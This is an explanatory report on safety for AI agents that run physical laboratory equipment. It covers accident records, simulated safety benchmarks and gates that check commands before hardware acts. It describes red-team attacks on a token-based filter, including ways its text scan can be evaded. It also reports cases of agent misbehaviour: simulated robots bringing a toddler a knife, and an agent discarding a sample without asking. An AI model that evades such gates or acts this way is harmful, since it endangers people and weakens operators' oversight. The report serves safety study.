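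All of these figures assume that failures are independent and that every step has the same failure rate. The second row also assumes that a repair leaves no hidden damage, and none of the rows includes repair time. Real laboratories break these assumptions, and *Physical AI* lists shared calibration errors, accumulated wear and contamination as reasons. The 1% failure rate is also hard to establish. A laboratory would need about 299 trials in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a step fails less than 1% of the time, and physical trials use up material.

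Copies help least when one cause can spoil all of them. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the stock solution for all three copies is contaminated. The chance that at least one copy survives falls from 94% to about 84%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 90%. Ievlev and colleagues had a similar problem when their ion source cut out during a measurement. The agent repeated the measurement on a spare spot, but the signal was about 30% too low because the source still had a fault. The agent then asked for help instead of using more spots, and the next attempt worked after an operator realigned the source.

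Copies also don't help if there isn't enough material to make them. A hospital may have only one small tissue sample from a patient. Dividing it into three might leave too little in each part for the test, which would make failure more likely.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone who runs a biology laboratory might find this contrast overdrawn. Technicians routinely replace spoiled plates, and they divide solutions into aliquots (small identical portions) so that an accident ruins only one portion. Robots can also sometimes restore a scene without human help. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents train real robots on tasks such as inserting a pin or picking up scissors, and call ready-made movement routines to reset the scene after each attempt.

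Software also has many permanent effects, such as the loss of data that had no backup. Of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's collection that change anything, 57% have the draft label "irreversible". *Parallax* (2026), a safety design for digital agents, saves the earlier state before every destructive action, on the principle that nothing within the system's control should be truly irreversible. The design makes an exception for emails and outside services.

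An individual physical action can be less serious than a digital one. Spoiling a plate of cheap cells, for example, is a smaller loss than publishing a customer's password. A rule that treated every physical action as more serious than every digital one would overrate some physical actions and underrate some digital ones. The effort and expense of putting an action right vary widely among both physical and digital actions.

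Physical backups protect against fewer mistakes than computer backups do. A complete snapshot of a computer can reverse any mistake inside that computer, including mistakes nobody thought of, and it can be reused without getting worse. An aliquot, a portion of a material that someone set aside beforehand, can replace only that material, and it ages in the freezer. It can't repair a bent robot arm or an injured hand.

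Irreversibility affects how agents can learn. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, depends on candidates that take few resources to generate and can be discarded without consequence. In discussing laboratories, it acknowledges that physical actions have no sandbox, so a consumed sample or a damaged robot arm stays that way. A digital agent can try a risky command in a copy of its environment and then delete the copy. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but the simulation may omit the crack or contaminant that causes the failure.

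The most useful distinction is therefore whether someone can copy a state and later write it back. This doesn't exactly match the distinction between digital and physical actions, because a digital agent can't undo a sent email or a settled payment by restoring a saved copy. A physical agent has this problem as soon as it touches its materials. To recover, it needs a second action that happens to reverse the first, spare material, or a person who can clean up.

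## How often do physical agents act unsafely?

How much these limits matter depends on how often robots and autonomous laboratories have accidents. Researchers have described what goes wrong in such laboratories, but they rarely give numbers. Most available figures come from simulated robots and from tests in which AI models answer questions about hazards.

### The accident record

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for autonomous laboratories, lists four kinds of incident. Reactions have overheated under conditions that an AI system recommended. Robots have collided with objects because their model of the space was incomplete or something blocked a sensor. Systems have mistaken one material for another and combined incompatible reagents. Departures from biological protocols have compromised containment. The list doesn't include the number of incidents of each kind or whether anyone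 was hurt.

In one case, an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with a by-product of the same mass, and the mass spectrometer could not distinguish them. The software treated the step as a success and continued, and the result was a complex mixture. *Safe-SDL* counts this mainly as a scientific failure, but it could have been dangerous if a later reagent had reacted violently with the by-product.

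*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), an article that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, describes potential accidents that "range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a vial falling without breaking. The article's description is not evidence of how often such accidents happen.

Small accidents are probably routine. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make new materials overnight, work stops when a rack jams or a sample spills. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student then gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras. The article doesn't report how often this happens.

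Other accidents may never be recorded. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, points out that laser scanners and force sensors don't detect a small spill, a stray vial or a contaminated glove in the robot's path. A robot may also drop a vial without detecting it.

Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how often robots act unsafely unless we also knew how much work they had done. Two spills in a week would be a poor result for a robot that made ten transfers but a good one for a robot that made ten thousand. *Safe-SDL* proposes counting incidents per operating hour, sorted by severity, but gives no values.

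A single laboratory would need a long time to show that its accident rate is low. If it records no incident in $n$ hours, its operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$ per hour, assuming the rate is constant. After a full year of continuous work (8,760 hours) without an incident, that limit is still about three incidents a year. Twenty similar laboratories with the same record could pool their data and lower the limit to about one incident per laboratory in seven years of continuous work.

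In 2014, according to APLU, an association of American public universities, the National Research Council recommended a central, anonymous system for reporting incidents and near misses in academic laboratories. *Safe-SDL* suggests something similar for autonomous laboratories. They may find it hard to start such a system, since many don't yet publish how reliable their ordinary results are. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that only a fraction of these laboratories repeat validation experiments or report how repeatable their benchmark results are.

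Crashes involving self-driving cars are better documented. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* used reports that five manufacturers filed between September 2014 and March 2017. The test cars had one crash per 42,017 miles, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. These rates are of little use for judging today's cars, and they need interpretation. The most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of a stationary autonomous one, which isn't an unsafe action by the autonomous car. In 60% of the cases the impact was below 10 miles per hour, and drivers of conventional cars may not report such minor crashes.

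*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones. Vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely than human-driven vehicles to have an accident in most similar situations.

### Why task success hides harm

Robot researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal. A program typically checks only the final positions of the objects, not how they got there. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. The bottle falls when the robot picks up the can, but an ordinary checker records a success because the can ends up on the plate.

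The safe success rate counts only the attempts that reach the goal without breaking a safety condition on the way. For $N$ attempts, let $S_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if it breaks a safety condition and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1-V_i)$$

Suppose a robot carries an open beaker of acid to a balance 100 times, with these results:

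| | No spill | Spill |
|---|---|---|
| The beaker reaches the balance | 50 | 30 |
| The beaker does not reach the balance | 15 | 5 |

The robot succeeded in 80% of its attempts, but succeeded safely in only 50%. It spilled acid in 35% of all attempts and in 37.5% of the successful ones. The number of spills is a poor measure by itself, because a robot that never moved would spill nothing.

### Laboratory tasks in simulation

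*SafeLab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this measure to simulated bench work. It includes 64 tasks in nine categories, 63 models of laboratory objects, and simulated liquids. An automated expert produced 6,400 demonstrations by solving the tasks.

The researchers tested five policies, which are programs that choose a robot's movements from what the robot observes. A vision-language-action model is one kind of policy. The safe success rate was more than 30 percentage points below the success rate in liquid handling, in operating instruments and in rearranging glassware. A laboratory that chose a robot by its success rate would therefore greatly overestimate how many samples would arrive without a spill or a broken container.

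The researchers then trained an additional component that makes limited corrections to a policy's movements without changing the policy. This raised the safe success rate in simulation by 33.1 to 43.0 percentage points. Because the corrections were limited, this suggests that much of the unsafe behavior came from small errors in carrying out a movement rather than from choosing the wrong one.

To check the simulator, the researchers had a real robot replay 50 recorded runs. The real outcome matched the simulator's safe or unsafe label in 43 of them (86%). With so few replays, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The direction of the seven mismatches also matters, because labeling a spill as safe is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

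The replays were "open-loop", meaning that the robot repeated the recorded movements without reacting to what happened. They therefore test how accurately the simulator assesses a given movement. A policy that works from real camera images might choose different movements, so its safe success rate on a real bench could be higher or lower than in the simulation.

### Household tasks in simulation

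Most robot policies are trained and compared on household tasks, and there are far more results for these tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. It leaves the tasks unchanged, so the success rates can be compared with earlier ones.

The checks cover eight kinds of violation. For example, no contact may exceed 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. The robot may not push an uninvolved object more than 5 mm or tilt a carried object more than 15°. Each check applies only where it makes sense, so there is no tilt limit when the task is to put a bottle into a wine rack.

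On the tabletop tasks, 15 of 18 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. All 15 still broke a safety condition in 18% to 28% of their runs. The kitchen tasks were harder. Nine policies attempted them 900 times each, and between 38% and 56% of their successful runs were unsafe. The policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 81.9% of its runs but was safe in only 50.1%. The second figure includes failed runs, so the two overlap as follows:

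| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 44.2% | 37.7% |
| Did not reach the goal | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that higher success does not make a policy safer, and they rank Xiaomi-Robotics-1 only sixth of nine by its share of safe runs. That is right for a single attempt, but its safe success rate of 44.2% is the highest of the nine. Counting unsafe runs per completed task, rather than per run, makes a large difference. The policy $\pi_0$ succeeded in 32.4% of its runs and was unsafe in 55.9%. If both robots tried again after each failure, $\pi_0$ would have about 1.7 unsafe runs for every completed task and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 about 0.6. Someone who needs a fixed number of tasks done would be safer with the more capable policy, provided that a failed attempt leaves the scene in a state where the robot can try again.

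A violation in these tests isn't necessarily harmful. Pushing a salt shaker 6 mm counts as one, as does hitting a cabinet with 500 newtons. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy included a violation, so the task or the threshold may be at fault. Fan and colleagues also rescored the runs with limits from half to 2.5 times the original ones, and the policies' ranking changed little. The comparisons between policies are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

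The force measurements are the least certain because the simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, and the force violations typically lasted no more than 200 milliseconds. A small test on a real arm gives some support to the main finding. Four of 26 successful runs were unsafe, based on video checked for only two of the eight kinds of violation. That is about 15%, but with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

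The usual training of these policies does not penalise unsafe routes to the goal, which may partly explain their unsafe behaviour. When Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train one tabletop policy further, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

### Before, during and after the task

Policies may be unsafe because they move clumsily or because they do things in the wrong order. To separate these causes, Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks, each with a hazard and at least one safe way to reach the goal. They sorted the tasks by when the hazard should first affect what the robot does:

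- In 27 tasks the robot has to deal with something before it moves the target, such as the bottle on top of the coffee can.
- In 40 tasks the danger lies in the movement itself. For example, the robot has to carry a dumbbell past a fragile pair of glasses.
- In 30 tasks the result can be unsafe. An orange that the robot drops onto a plate from too high may count as delivered and then roll away, so the simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal.

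Four policies attempted each task 30 times with an ordinary instruction. The table gives their combined results.

| When the hazard matters | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving the target | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After reaching the goal | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

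The robots did best at avoiding obstacles and worst at tasks that required another step first. In a laboratory, a robot that skips such a step might pull out a tray while a flask is still standing on it, and smoother movement wouldn't prevent that.

Telling the robot to be careful hardly helped. A general request to complete the task safely raised the safe success rate from 9.8% to 10.1%. Naming the specific hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move the can until the bottle was safely out of the way, reduced the success rate to 22.0% and the safe success rate to 5.9%. This may be because the policies learned mostly from short commands and performed badly on longer ones. Written warnings are not a substitute for safeguards with these policies.

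The automatic scoring seems sound. People watched 240 of the runs without seeing the program's verdicts. The program had flagged 98.8% of the runs they considered unsafe, and they agreed with 95.8% of its alarms. But the tests took place only in simulation, with no sensor noise or real material damage. The researchers also deliberately put a hazard into every task, so the 71% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, where many tasks contain no such hazard.

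### Recognising a hazard

A robot has to recognise a hazard before it can react to it. In many designs for autonomous laboratories, a general AI model looks at the scene and plans the steps, and a separate policy moves the arm. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning model. The team recorded scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras, and prepared 164 tasks with 1,439 questions.

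The 33 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also had to list the unsafe factors in their own words, explain the danger and write a plan. In the most dangerous scenes, the right plan was to stop and warn someone or to refuse the task. People with relevant training took the same test for comparison.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Rated a high-risk scene too low |
|---|---|---|---|
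| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score. Multiple-choice results predicted safety scores poorly. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in the last two rows, answered the same number of questions correctly, but their safety scores differ by almost ten points.

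The safety score is an average of ten measures, so 53.7 is not the percentage of plans that were safe. Some of the measures penalise excessive caution. GPT-5.2 found 60.8% of the hazard patterns on the experts' lists, but only 26.4% of the patterns it named were on those lists. In a laboratory, a false warning is usually a smaller problem than a missed danger. The last column, which counts only underestimates of the danger in high-risk scenes, is therefore more worrying than the score. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in about a third of high-risk scenes, and trained people made it in about one in eighteen.

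The models had difficulty partly because they attended too little to transparent glassware and, with low-resolution images, missed small details such as hazard symbols. Close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful than distant views for judging hazards. A laboratory could act on this fairly cheaply by installing better cameras.

The ranking is also uncertain. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write many of the tasks, which may have favoured that model, and GPT-4o to help grade the open answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since the test, so the gap between models and trained people may now be smaller.

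Zhou and colleagues introduced LabSafety Bench in 2024 to test knowledge of laboratory safety, without a robot's view of a scene. It has 3,128 items, according to Sun and colleagues, and covers identifying hazards, judging procedures and choosing a response to an emergency. *Safe-SDL* reports that models frequently failed to identify hazardous situations in the benchmark, and gives this as its main reason for putting safeguards outside the model. That precaution is sensible, but a wrong answer leads to an accident only if the laboratory acts on it and no other safeguard intervenes, such as a chemist who reads the plan or an interlock (a mechanism that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds).

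### From test results to accident rates

The step from a test result to an accident rate can be written as a product. Let $a$ be the number of attempts per hour, $v$ the share of attempts that break a safety condition, and $h$ the chance that such a violation causes real harm despite all safeguards. Then

$$\text{accidents per hour} = a \times v \times h$$

The same violation rate can lead to very different numbers of accidents, depending on how often a violation causes one. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts an hour and breaks a condition in 18% of them, like the safest policies on the tabletop tasks. That is 3.6 violations an hour, or about 31,500 in a year of continuous work. There will be about three accidents a year if one violation in 10,000 causes an accident, and about 315 if one in 100 does.

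Simulated tests estimate $v$, but only for the tasks that the researchers chose. They can show which of two policies violates fewer conditions, or at what point in a task things go wrong, without risking real glassware. They don't measure $h$, which depends on what is in the beaker, who is standing nearby and whether the laboratory has a way to stop the robot. Question-based tests are even less direct evidence about accidents. A model that overlooks hazards will probably write worse plans and so raise $v$, but these tests don't show by how much.

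A simulation can reproduce a real accident rate if there are good records to compare it with. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in simulated traffic at a roundabout, compared with 1.21 at the real one. The researchers could also check the types and severity of the simulated crashes, because police had recorded the real ones from 2016 to 2020. Checking a laboratory simulator in the same way would require a similar record of spills, collisions and broken glass, along with the number of hours the robots had worked.

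## How can an action be checked before it reaches the hardware?

Checking a command before a machine carries it out can lower the share of attempts that break a safety condition, and a mistake found at this stage wastes no material. Laboratories can't copy physical materials such as acid into a sandbox, so they rehearse actions with substitutes. They also use software that checks each command against a set of rules and limits.

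### Substitutes for the real bench

A simulator calculates how a machine would move. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine or laboratory, and sensor readings update it to match the real one. A test rig replaces expensive equipment with cheap hardware that can safely break. Stand-in materials are harmless substances used in place of dangerous or scarce ones, such as water instead of acid.

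| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The arm's path runs through the centrifuge | The centrifuge is not where the model places it |
| Digital twin | The beaker is already nearly full | A change that no sensor reports |
| Test rig | The program never closes the gripper | Faults that depend on the real instrument |
| Stand-in materials | A tube leaks | The real liquid foams, heats up or gives off fumes |

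Water can be a poor substitute in a rehearsal, even for harmless liquids. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of several laboratory pilots by the technology company noze, an agent at the biotechnology company Genentech looked for the pipetting speed that best matched an expert's transfers. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a protein solution. Rehearsing only with water would have led the agent to a speed about 14 times the best one for the protein solution.

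Reading the agent's plan takes less effort than a rehearsal, but it doesn't show how the agent will interpret its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded safely to text descriptions, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their environment and acted unsafely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not a rate for ordinary use. But a plan to fetch an object can be harmless as text and dangerous in practice if the robot picks up the wrong object.

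### One liquid transfer, six checks

Suppose an agent wants a robot to add 5 ml of hydrochloric acid from bottle A to beaker B with a pipette. A laboratory could check the command in six steps, starting with the easiest:

1. **Format.** The command must name a known bottle, beaker and pipette, and give the volume as a number with a unit. "Add some acid" fails.
2. **Device limits.** If the pipette holds 10 ml, a command for 5 ml passes and one for 50 ml fails.
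3. **Current state.** The beaker holds 50 ml and already contains 48 ml. The command is within the pipette's limit, but the beaker would overflow.
4. **Simulated motion.** The software calculates the arm's whole path. *Safe-SDL* gives the order for a pipette as two horizontal movements and then a descent, with the same movements in reverse on the way out. If the arm moved sideways before lifting the tip, it would knock the beaker over.
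5. **Chemical compatibility.** The software looks up what is in the beaker. If it is bleach, the acid would release toxic chlorine gas.
6. **Release.** The system sends the hardware exactly the command that passed. If anyone has changed the volume or the beaker since then, the checks start again.

Limits and formats are easy to check because someone can write them down completely. Chemical compatibility is much harder to check. A table of forbidden pairs may not be enough, because the order of mixing can matter. Slowly adding concentrated sulphuric acid to water is routine, but adding water to the acid can make it boil and spatter. A table also can't include a substance that the laboratory has just made for the first time.

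### Rules, cardboard and a working laboratory

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule checker for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Programmers there had forgotten to include the command that opens a powder dispenser's glass door before the robot arm goes in, and the door broke.

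The researchers took their rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing programs and conversations with its staff. Eleven rules apply to most laboratories. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and the door may not close while the arm is inside. Three of the eleven would apply to the acid transfer: neither container may have a stopper; the first must contain something and the second must have room; and no setting may exceed its limit. None of the rules concerns chemical compatibility.

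Four more rules apply only to the Hein Lab. One allows liquid only in a container that already holds a solid. This suits an experiment on dissolving powders, but it would block the acid transfer if beaker B were empty.

For each action, RABIT stores a precondition, which must hold beforehand, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. It handles a command as follows:

1. It compares the current state of the devices with the precondition and stops the experiment if the precondition doesn't hold.
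2. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it checks the path for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only the destination.
3. It calculates the expected state $S_{\text{expected}}$ from the postcondition and lets the device act.
4. It asks the devices for their actual state $S_{\text{actual}}$ and stops the experiment if $S_{\text{actual}} \neq S_{\text{expected}}$.

Testing such a tool requires giving it unsafe commands, which a fault in the tool would let through. Wattoo and colleagues therefore started with a simulator of the laboratory's robot arm and added the other devices as simple boxes. They then built a test rig from two educational robot arms and a set of toys and cardboard models. They used the tool in the working laboratory only after these two stages.

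On the test rig, a collaborator played the part of an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working programs. RABIT detected 8 of them. It detected 12 after the researchers improved it, and 13 when they also added the simulator. The table shows the results for the improved version without the simulator.

| Worst likely damage | Changes | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
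| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the platform or cheap objects | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

The faults it missed at first had several causes:

- The collaborator deleted the command to pick up a vial, and the arm carried out the rest of the experiment without one. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT couldn't detect this even after the improvements.
- An arm carrying a vial moved too low and smashed it on the platform. RABIT had used the dimensions of an empty arm. The researchers corrected this.
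- Two arms from different manufacturers collided. When the researchers converted the arms' positions to a shared coordinate system, the average error was 3 cm. They instead allowed only one arm to move at a time, or separated the arms' work areas with a virtual wall.
- One arm silently skipped a movement to a point it could not reach. It then went straight to the next point, which could take it through an obstacle. The simulator detected this case.

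Wattoo and colleagues improved the tool after seeing which faults it had missed, so the later figures partly measure how well they fixed known problems. The initial detection rate of eight out of 16 is probably a better guide to how the tool would perform on unforeseen faults. The tool raised no false alarms during testing, which matters because people tend to ignore a system that often stops them for no reason.

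Checking the rules alone added about 0.03 seconds to each command. With the simulator, the delay was about two seconds, mostly because of its graphical display. To set up the tool, one laboratory researcher spent about three hours entering the devices' details, and the developers spent another four correcting them. One of the errors was a minus sign in a position. If such an error stays in the settings, the checker will enforce the wrong rule.

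### Permission for one exact command

RABIT checked programs written by people. An agent that writes its own programs may produce dozens in a night, and nobody will have read them before they run. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a check for this situation, described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their laboratory uses electric fields to trap ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum and lasers to control them. The ARTIQ software times the laser pulses and voltages.

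The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, has no direct connection to the equipment. All its requests go to a safety filter, which forwards a request only if it has issued an authorisation token for it. When the agent submits a new program, the filter does the following:

1. It scans the program's text for forbidden constructs, such as commands that reach the operating system of the control computer.
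2. It runs the program in a simulator on a separate computer. Software models replace the devices, and the simulator lists every operation the program would send to them.
3. It compares each frequency, signal strength, voltage and pulse with the limits that an operator has set for that particular device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a token that is valid for this exact request and expires when the program runs.

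In the liquid transfer, a token of this kind for 5 ml could not release 50 ml or release 5 ml twice. But if the agent requested another 5 ml, the filter would issue a new token, because the second 5 ml would also be within the limits. The filter does not check whether the agent meant to give a second dose.

The agent needs a token from a person for some actions, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, which would lose all of them. A person must also authorise commands to instruments that the simulator does not cover, and can allow a set number of repetitions. The filter always rejects commands to the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, so no error in the filter could let it turn the oven on.

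The agent could still do useful work under these restrictions. It wrote a series of calibration programs, from cooling the ions to measuring how long their quantum state lasts. With repeated advice from the operator, it also cancelled magnetic noise from the power line, which extended the usable time from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds. The noise cancellation used a signal generator outside the simulator, so it required tokens from a person as well as the automatic check.

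Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter with 1,932 programs and about 250 tests of its internal connections, using a second installation that had live control hardware but no trapped ions. The filter rejected every intended action above a configured limit, including those that reached it gradually through a loop. It also approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs. If those programs are typical, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. The filter doesn't use a language model to make its decisions, so a misleading sentence in a log file can't cause it to approve a command.

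The attacks also revealed gaps. Someone can rewrite a forbidden construct so that the text scan misses it. The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. One file-scanning function could run a program before the filter had reviewed it. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. The filter would then reject anything not on the list, which might occasionally block a legitimate program.

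The paper is inconsistent about how the filter handles commands to devices for which the operator has set no limits. The filter blocks these commands and refers them to a person according to the description of the design, but lets them through according to the summary of the attacks. A laboratory that wants to copy the system would have to test this itself.

### Limits in the device driver

Wang and colleagues' filter works automatically only with ARTIQ equipment, and a person has to authorise commands to other instruments. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which applies to any device with a programming interface and works with any AI model. Its central component is a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. The agent uses simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one.

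The user describes the device in ordinary language, for example by giving the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns these descriptions into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. The agent can then use information that used to be in paper manuals. However, a mistake in the description can become a mistake in the limits, as with the minus sign in the Hein Lab. At the end of August the specification was not yet public, so outsiders couldn't examine how the drivers enforce their limits.

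The most relevant evidence so far comes from a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent controlled a liquid handler, a robot arm, cameras and an instrument that reads sample plates. Anthropic says that experiments ran about three times faster than before. As noze reports, the researchers also created six faults on purpose:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was busy
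- a disconnected camera
- an unreachable device
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. But even if the six were a random sample of possible faults, this result would be compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of them. They were also faults that a camera or a device can report directly. None involved the wrong liquid in the right plate, which might look normal to every sensor.

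The agent also had to judge the result of a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. In the first run, the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated the signal, and the data fitted the expected curve badly. The agent discarded the plate, repeated the experiment on a fresh one with a maximum of 100 micrograms per millilitre, and accepted the new result without asking anyone.

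This decision was reasonable because the laboratory had another plate and more of the material. But throwing a sample away is irreversible, and the six faults tested only whether it was safe for the devices to move. If the sample had been irreplaceable, the agent could have set the plate aside until the second run had worked.

Device limits also don't help when a series of permitted actions makes things worse. In the Genentech pilot, bubbles in the protein solution caused pipetting errors. According to noze, the agent first responded by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirs the liquid and creates more bubbles. Each attempt could stay within every limit. The researchers had to tell the agent that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less.

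### A transaction that cannot be rolled back

*Safe-SDL* proposes to treat each laboratory operation like a database transaction. It begins with an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system may work on its own. The term comes from self-driving cars. If $x$ describes the current state of the laboratory, with its temperatures, positions and materials, then the permitted states are

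$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0,\ i = 1, \dots, m\}$$

Each function $c_i$ represents one requirement. For a 50 ml beaker that contains $V$ millilitres, the function could be $c_1(x) = V - 50$. If the beaker holds 48 ml, adding 5 ml gives $c_1 = 3$, which is above zero, so the system must refuse the action. Chemical compatibility and the order of steps can also be requirements, if someone can express them as functions.

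An operation then goes through six phases. The last column of the table lists what the system could restore if the acid transfer failed in each phase.

| Phase | The acid transfer | What an abort can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks for 5 ml, and the system logs its reasons | Everything |
| Lock | The system reserves the bottle, pipette and beaker and reads the sensors | Everything |
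| Simulate | A digital twin runs the whole transfer | Everything |
| Validate | The system checks the simulated states against the requirements | Everything |
| Execute | The robot moves the acid while sensors measure the result | The arm's position, but not the separate liquids |
| Confirm | The system compares the result with the target | Only the accuracy of the records |

The simulation covers the whole path from the current state to the target, because a heater set to 60 °C might briefly reach an unsafe 75 °C even if its starting and final temperatures are safe. *Safe-SDL* also includes control barrier functions, which correct commands while a machine is moving.

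According to *Safe-SDL*, a failure during validation or execution leads to an abort "with appropriate rollback". Before execution, the system can roll back fully because only data has changed. Once execution begins, restoring the data does not undo physical changes. Suppose the pipette jams when 2 of the 5 ml of acid are in the beaker. If the system restored the record saved at the start, as a database would, the record would wrongly show no acid in the beaker. The system should instead record the 2 ml, or record the amount as unknown if no sensor has measured it.

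A database normally releases its locks after an abort because the data is back in its earlier state. If the laboratory did the same, another experiment could reserve a beaker containing an unknown amount of acid. It would be safer to release the undamaged equipment and keep the beaker locked until someone has measured or discarded the contents.

Databases avoid part of this problem by delaying actions that they can't undo until the rest of the transaction has succeeded. A laboratory can similarly delay dispensing acid until it has checked the beaker, the path and the pipette, but it can't confirm that the correct amount has arrived until the acid is in the beaker.

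### What a simulation leaves out

A dangerous action can pass a simulation because the simulator's model of the laboratory is wrong. When actions were replayed on a real robot, the results sometimes contradicted those from SafeLab's simulator. Other simulators leave out the relevant physics. The ion laboratory's simulator lists the commands each device would receive but doesn't calculate what the lasers would do to the ions, so a program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment.

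*Safe-SDL* suggests using simple models, which run in less than a second, for routine operations and detailed models of flows and reactions for risky ones. This saves time, but someone has to decide beforehand which operations are routine. Detailed simulation is least reliable for new materials, where *Safe-SDL* considers it most necessary. Laboratories often make a new material because nobody yet knows how it behaves, so the simulator lacks the data it needs.

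Programs that react to measurements cause another problem. Suppose a program pours water until a balance shows 5 grams. If the simulated balance always shows zero, the simulated pouring never ends. Similarly, the light detector in Wang and colleagues' simulator always reports zero, so the simulator follows only one of the paths that a program might take. The text scan looks for and rejects programs whose commands depend on a measurement, but it may miss some.

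Simulating every path is rarely practical. A program that makes $n$ measurements, each with two possible outcomes, can take up to $2^n$ paths. With 20 measurements, that is 1,048,576 paths, which would take about 12 days to simulate at one per second. If a loop continues until a measurement reaches some value, the number of paths may have no fixed limit. Such a loop can be given a limit outside the program. For example, if it pumps water into a dish, the pump can draw from a reservoir that contains only as much water as the dish can hold.

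### When the state changes after the check

A check's result can also be out of date by the time the machine moves. For example, a technician may put a bottle in the arm's path after a simulation has found the path clear. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The locks in *Safe-SDL* prevent other software from using the same equipment, but they don't prevent a person from moving a beaker.

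The risk grows with the delay. Suppose that something on the bench changes twice an hour on average, at random times. The chance of at least one change in $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-2t}$$

The chance is about 28% if a command waits ten minutes for someone's approval, but about 0.3% if the machine acts five seconds after the check. A laboratory that requires human approval should therefore repeat the automatic checks after the approval.

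A check can also rely on out-of-date limits. When Wang and colleagues' filter approves a program, it stores a fingerprint of the text to avoid simulating the same program again. If the operator later lowers a voltage limit, a program that passed under the old limit can still run until the operator deletes its approval by hand. The researchers chose this design because repeating every simulation after each change would take too long during routine tuning. A simple alternative would be to include a version number for the limits in the fingerprint, so that old approvals no longer match after a change. The filter would then simulate a program again only when the agent next submits it.

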